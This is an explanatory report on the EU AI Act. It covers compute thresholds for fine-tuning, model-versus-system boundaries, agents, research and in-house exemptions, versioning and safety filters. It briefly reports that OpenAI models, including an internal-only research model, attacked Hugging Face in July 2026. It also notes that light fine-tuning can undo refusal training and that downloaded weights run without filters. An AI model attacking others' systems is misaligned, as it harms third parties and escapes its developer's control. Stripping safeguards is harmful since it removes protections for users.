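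The Annex to the guidelines gives a formula for estimating this computation, C, for some large language models that use all their parameters for every token (a word or part of a word):

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. If the model has 70 billion parameters and Kestrel tunes it on 100 million tokens, or about 100,000 applications of 1,000 tokens each, the result is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP. Each pass through the data counts, so three passes would take about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP.

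The threshold depends on what Kestrel knows about the original model. If Kestrel knows or can estimate the original computation, it takes a third of that figure. Otherwise it takes a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other GPAI model. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this gives the following thresholds:

| Original training computation | Threshold for the modification | Tokens needed to reach it |
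|---|---|---|
| Known: 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP (15 trillion tokens) | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 trillion |
| Unknown, model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 7.9 trillion |
| Unknown, any other GPAI model | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 79 billion |

Kestrel's 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP is about 1/800 of the lowest threshold. Kestrel would need about 79 million applications to reach that threshold. A firm that tunes models heavily should try to find out the original model's training compute, because in the table's example, not knowing it lowers the threshold for a model without systemic risk by a factor of more than 60.

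Kestrel reaches the model through an API, so it may not know the number of parameters either, but that hardly matters here. Even with 10 trillion parameters, tuning on 100 million tokens would take 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a fifth of the lowest threshold. It is also debatable whether Kestrel modifies the model when it tunes through an API. A footnote in the guidelines lists control over the model's weights as an important factor, and the AI company usually keeps that control when it offers tuning through an API.

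Computation is an imperfect measure of how much a model has changed. A small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which could affect systemic risk far more than Kestrel's tuning on CVs does. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a firm that did this as the provider of a new model. The guidelines also don't bind the courts. But the Commission's position on ordinary fine-tuning is clear, and it expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present.

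If Kestrel did exceed the threshold, its duties as a model provider would cover only the modification. It would have to document its changes, and its copyright policy and training summary would cover only the data it had added. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission would presume that the modified model had it too, and Kestrel would also have to notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties.

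Below the threshold, Kestrel keeps every duty it has for its screening tool, and fine-tuning makes some of them harder. Kestrel now has its own training data, and the quality criteria in Article 10 plainly apply to that data. If the recruiters who handled the old applications favoured men for technical jobs, the tuned model may learn to do the same. If Kestrel tunes the model after the tool has passed its conformity assessment and the change is substantial, it could have to repeat the assessment.

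## Agents, research demos and in-house models: where the line is hard to draw

The one-third threshold for fine-tuning applies to how much a company has changed a model, but neither the AI Act nor the European Commission's guidelines define where a model ends. If Kestrel rewrote its instructions to the model, or connected it to a database of past job descriptions, it would have to know whether it had changed the model at all before it could apply the threshold. Sun and colleagues wrote *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* to answer this kind of question.

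### A proposed boundary

They searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 that use a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They screened 896 papers and kept 37. They also searched laws, standards and policy documents by hand, mainly from the EU, the United States and China.

Most official definitions go back to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and through it to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In the OECD's 2019 version, a model represented the system's surroundings. A robot's model might be a stored map, for example, while another part of its software decided where to go. By 2024 the OECD described a model as the component that makes inferences, though the same document also used the word in several other senses. The newer sense suits language models, which produce the answer themselves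 and aren't obviously models of anything. The OECD deliberately left liability out of its definitions, but the EU used closely related wording in a law that has to assign duties to particular companies.

For today's neural networks, Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of "trained parameters and their architecture", where architecture means the exact computation that turns an input into an output. A system consists of one or more models, an interface with the outside world, and the configuration that connects the parts. They sort the borderline components as follows:

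| Component | Part of the model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Training sets them |
| Fine-tuning adapter (a small set of extra weights attached to a finished model) | Yes | Trained, and not used on its own |
| System prompt (standing instructions from the company that runs the product) | No | An input without trained parameters |
| Database that the product searches for answers | No | Holds data, not trained parameters |
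| Temperature (how random the output is) | No | A setting |
| Input or output filter | Unclear | Some filters are trained, others follow fixed rules |

Under this scheme, Kestrel's new instructions and database would not change the model, but fine-tuning would. The scheme doesn't specify how large a change must be to create a new model.

The filter is the weakest entry. In their tables, Sun and colleagues allow that a filter with trained parameters may be part of the model, but when they discuss EU law they call output filters system-level components. The second classification is more workable, because under the first a company could move a safeguard from the system into the model simply by replacing a list of banned words with a small neural network. Another of their rules supports the second classification. Trained parts belong to one model if they produce a single inference together and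 can't do so separately, and a filter can usually work separately.

The proposal matches Recital 97 on the main point, that a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components. The two are harder to reconcile when a company sells access through an API. An API takes inputs from outside and delivers outputs, so it arguably counts as the interface that makes a system, yet Recital 97 lists the API as a way to market a *model*. Sun and colleagues also treat a model behind an API as a model, but they would need a narrower definition of "interface" to justify this.

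### Agents

An AI agent can take actions, such as running code or booking a flight, as well as answer questions. The Act doesn't mention agents as a category. The European Commission says on its Service Desk that an agent typically contains at least one GPAI model and is itself an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface. The rules for GPAI models and the rules for AI systems therefore both apply.

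Suppose a company sells an agent that arranges business travel and runs on another company's model. Like Kestrel, the seller is the provider of the system but not of the model. Besides disclosing that the agent is an AI, the seller may have to build in safeguards to keep it from manipulating users or exploiting their vulnerabilities in ways that Article 5 prohibits.

Agents can also affect how the Commission classifies the model. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training used less than 10^25 FLOP, and it notes that the model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. But tools such as a web browser or a payment service are outside the model on almost any definition, and a downstream company may connect them, so a model's classification can depend partly on components outside it.

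The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) objects that agents do not fit neatly into either "high-risk AI system" or "GPAI model", because they work across changing tasks and much of the risk depends on how someone deploys them. This is a fair criticism of the duties that follow from the existing definitions, though it doesn't refute the Commission, which claims only that those definitions cover agents. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended use, and a company may sell an agent just for "office work". A customer who then uses it to rank job applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system without having designed any of it.

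The outer boundary of an agent is also unclear. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the tools available to an agent are part of the system. If they are, the travel agent might include an airline's booking site, which the agent's seller doesn't control. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

### Research demos and uploads

Besides publishing a paper, AI researchers often upload the model to a platform such as GitHub or Hugging Face, and some put a demo online for anyone to try. Wernick and Meding (2026) argue in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that researchers who do this may lose the Act's research exemptions.

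A demo can count as an AI system because it gives the model a user interface. A file of weights has no interface, although the difference is small if the hosting platform lets visitors run the model on its page. Uploading only the weights may still place the model on the market, even if the download is free.

The Act has two relevant exemptions. Article 2(6) covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Wernick and Meding read this narrowly. In their view, a lab may use the model itself or hand it directly to a collaborator, but publishing it is a separate step that the article doesn't mention. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or enters service. This mainly protects companies still developing a product, and it ends on release.

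Wernick and Meding's argument is weakest where they suggest that publishing a model may not be part of research. They rely on a dictionary that defines research as "systematic investigation", but other scientists often need the code and the model to check a result, and the major machine learning conferences encourage authors to release both. Researchers have a better defence in Article 3(10), under which supplying a model counts as making it available on the market only if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity". Wernick and Meding acknowledge that the meaning of this phrase is unsettled. A university lab that posts its model weights for free, with no product planned, has a good case that this isn't commercial. The research unit of a large technology company would find the defence harder to use.

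Most academic models are too small or too narrow to be GPAI models, so a lab that uploads a network for scoring CVs has no duties under the Act's chapter on GPAI models. A public demo of the same network could be a high-risk system if the lab intended employers to use it for real hiring. Releasing a GPAI model without systemic risk as open source can exempt the provider from the documentation duties, as the European Commission explains, but the provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 2(12) separately exempts open-source systems, but not high-risk systems, prohibited practices or systems covered by the transparency duties in Article 50.

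### Models that stay inside the company

A company can also use a model without releasing it to anyone. The rule in Recital 97 under which releasing ChatGPT also releases its model applies equally when a provider puts its own system into service, which includes using it in-house. The European Commission gives three conditions for an exception, all of which must be met:

- The company uses the model only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others.
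- The use does not affect people's rights.
- The model does not have systemic risk.

A bank that trained a GPAI model to summarise its own meeting minutes could probably rely on the exception, but it could not if it used the model to answer customers or assess loan applications. A model with systemic risk can never qualify, however trivial the use.

Whether the Act covers in-house models became a practical question after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites OpenAI's own report that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. It argues that the Act may cover such models even if the company never releases them.

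In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) examines four readings of Article 2(1) that would bring internal use within the Act, and the objections to them. One objection is that Article 2(1)(a) mentions "putting into service" only for AI systems. For GPAI models it mentions only placing on the market, which a company that keeps a model to itself doesn't appear to do. Pistillo replies that leading developers rarely use a bare model internally but build it into a system with tools and permissions, and that under Recital 97 the model then counts as placed on the market.

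Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, argues instead that the Act has a structural gap. Article 3(63) excludes models in research, development or prototyping before their release, and the provider's duties start when a model is placed on the market. The commentary argues that the legislators had finished products in mind and did not foresee that a model could cause serious harm during testing. Even Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* concedes that internal models are "not obviously" covered, and contrasts the Act with California's Senate Bill 53, which expressly mentions internal deployment.

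The argument that the Act covers in-house models is strongest when staff in the EU use a very capable model in their daily work, because Article 3(11) includes a provider's own use in the Union in its definition of putting into service. It is weaker for a model that only engineers in California use, and weaker still for one that is only being tested. At an AI company, though, daily work can also be research, for instance when a model writes the code that trains its successor. The argument also depends heavily on a recital, and the Court of Justice may not accept that a recital can extend the definition of placing on the market.

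The European Commission also maintains that some duties apply during development, since Article 55 refers to risks that may stem from the development of a model. However, it makes this argument about models intended for the market. The argument is harder to apply if a company never plans to release a model, so it may not help with one like OpenAI's.

The answer also affects which incidents public authorities learn about. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

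### A new name need not mean a new model

OpenAI's deadlines depend on when it first marketed each model, so it needs to know which releases count as separate models. The European Commission wrote in March 2025 that different stages of a model's development are not different models. In its July 2025 guidelines, it said that a model's life begins at the start of the large pre-training run, the long first phase in which a network learns from most of its data. Anything the same provider later develops from that run counts as the same model.

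Suppose a company released a model in June 2025 and an improved version in November. If both came from the same pre-training run, they are one model, and the company has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance. If the November version came from a new run, it had to comply on the day of its release. The version number doesn't affect the deadline. Outsiders often can't tell which deadline applies, because companies don't always disclose which releases share a run.

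The opposite also happens. ChatGPT has kept its name while OpenAI replaced the models behind it several times.

Under the rule, a company like Kestrel can become the provider of a new model if its modification is large enough, while the original provider can train its model further for as long as it likes without creating a new one. This makes sense for allocating duties, since the original provider is already responsible. But further training can make a model considerably more capable, and an earlier risk assessment may no longer be accurate.

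The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice deals with this problem for models with systemic risk. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must describe the different versions of a model in a report to the AI Office, and update the report if further training, new tools or more computation at the time of use materially change what the model can do. If the change is deliberate, the signatory must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. It must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

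The names of companies' safety documents don't reliably show where the boundary lies either. Sun and colleagues point out that OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 but "System Cards" from GPT-4 onwards, and that Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes product-level safety filtering.

### Filters and other safeguards outside the model

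When a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the refusal may come from the model, which learned in training to decline, or from a separate filter that blocked the request or the reply. The user may not be able to tell which. Under the Safety and Security chapter, both count as ways to reduce the risk from a *model*. Its examples of safety measures include filtering inputs and outputs, limiting API access to vetted users, and changing the training data and the model's behaviour.

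The chapter states that it is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". But in the same recital, signatories recognise that they should consider the system architecture and other software around the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. According to the text from the Future of Life Institute, a signatory that runs its own products must monitor the model inside them. It must also give the AI Office the system prompt, explain its assumptions about how others will build the model into systems, and update its report if those uses change materially.

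OpenAI can partly meet a duty that applies to its model by adding a filter to ChatGPT, and it can't assess GPT-4 properly without considering ChatGPT. The Commission's principle that the model rules apply regardless of how a model is used works well for the training summary, which is the same for every product, but less well for systemic risk. Under the definition Sun and colleagues propose, a model offered through a filtered API is still the same model when its weights are posted for download, but anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter. The Code therefore requires safety measures that take the release strategy into account.

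Despite this overlap, Sun and colleagues think the distinction is worth keeping as far as it matches a real division of work between companies that can foresee and prevent different harms. One of their examples is a criminal case over AlienChat, a Chinese companion app built on another company's language model. The app's two developers argued that the model was inherently able to produce sexual content. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted them because they had shaped the app's behaviour through its system prompts, safety settings and design. Rules for models alone would not have covered what they did, but such rules are still useful because without them the model's developer would have little reason to test for dangers common to every app.

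A strict separation can also let a company keep the part of a product that regulators didn't restrict. Clearview AI sold a facial recognition service built on billions of images from the internet. A US settlement restricted access to its database of faces but not to its algorithm, which Clearview could still sell in the United States. European regulators objected to the whole process, from collecting the images to converting the faces into data.

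CERRE criticises the Act for assuming a largely linear chain from model to system to deployer. The Act barely mentions cloud services and platforms that host large numbers of models, although they could be well placed to monitor risks and pass on information. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) found in September that many of the issues most important to providers of systems and GPAI models were still unclear.

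The provider of a new model could state in its documentation exactly what it counts as part of the model, a modest remedy that Sun and colleagues support. Kestrel would then know whether the filter it relies on belongs to the model or the API, and whether it would have to build its own if it switched to a downloaded copy.
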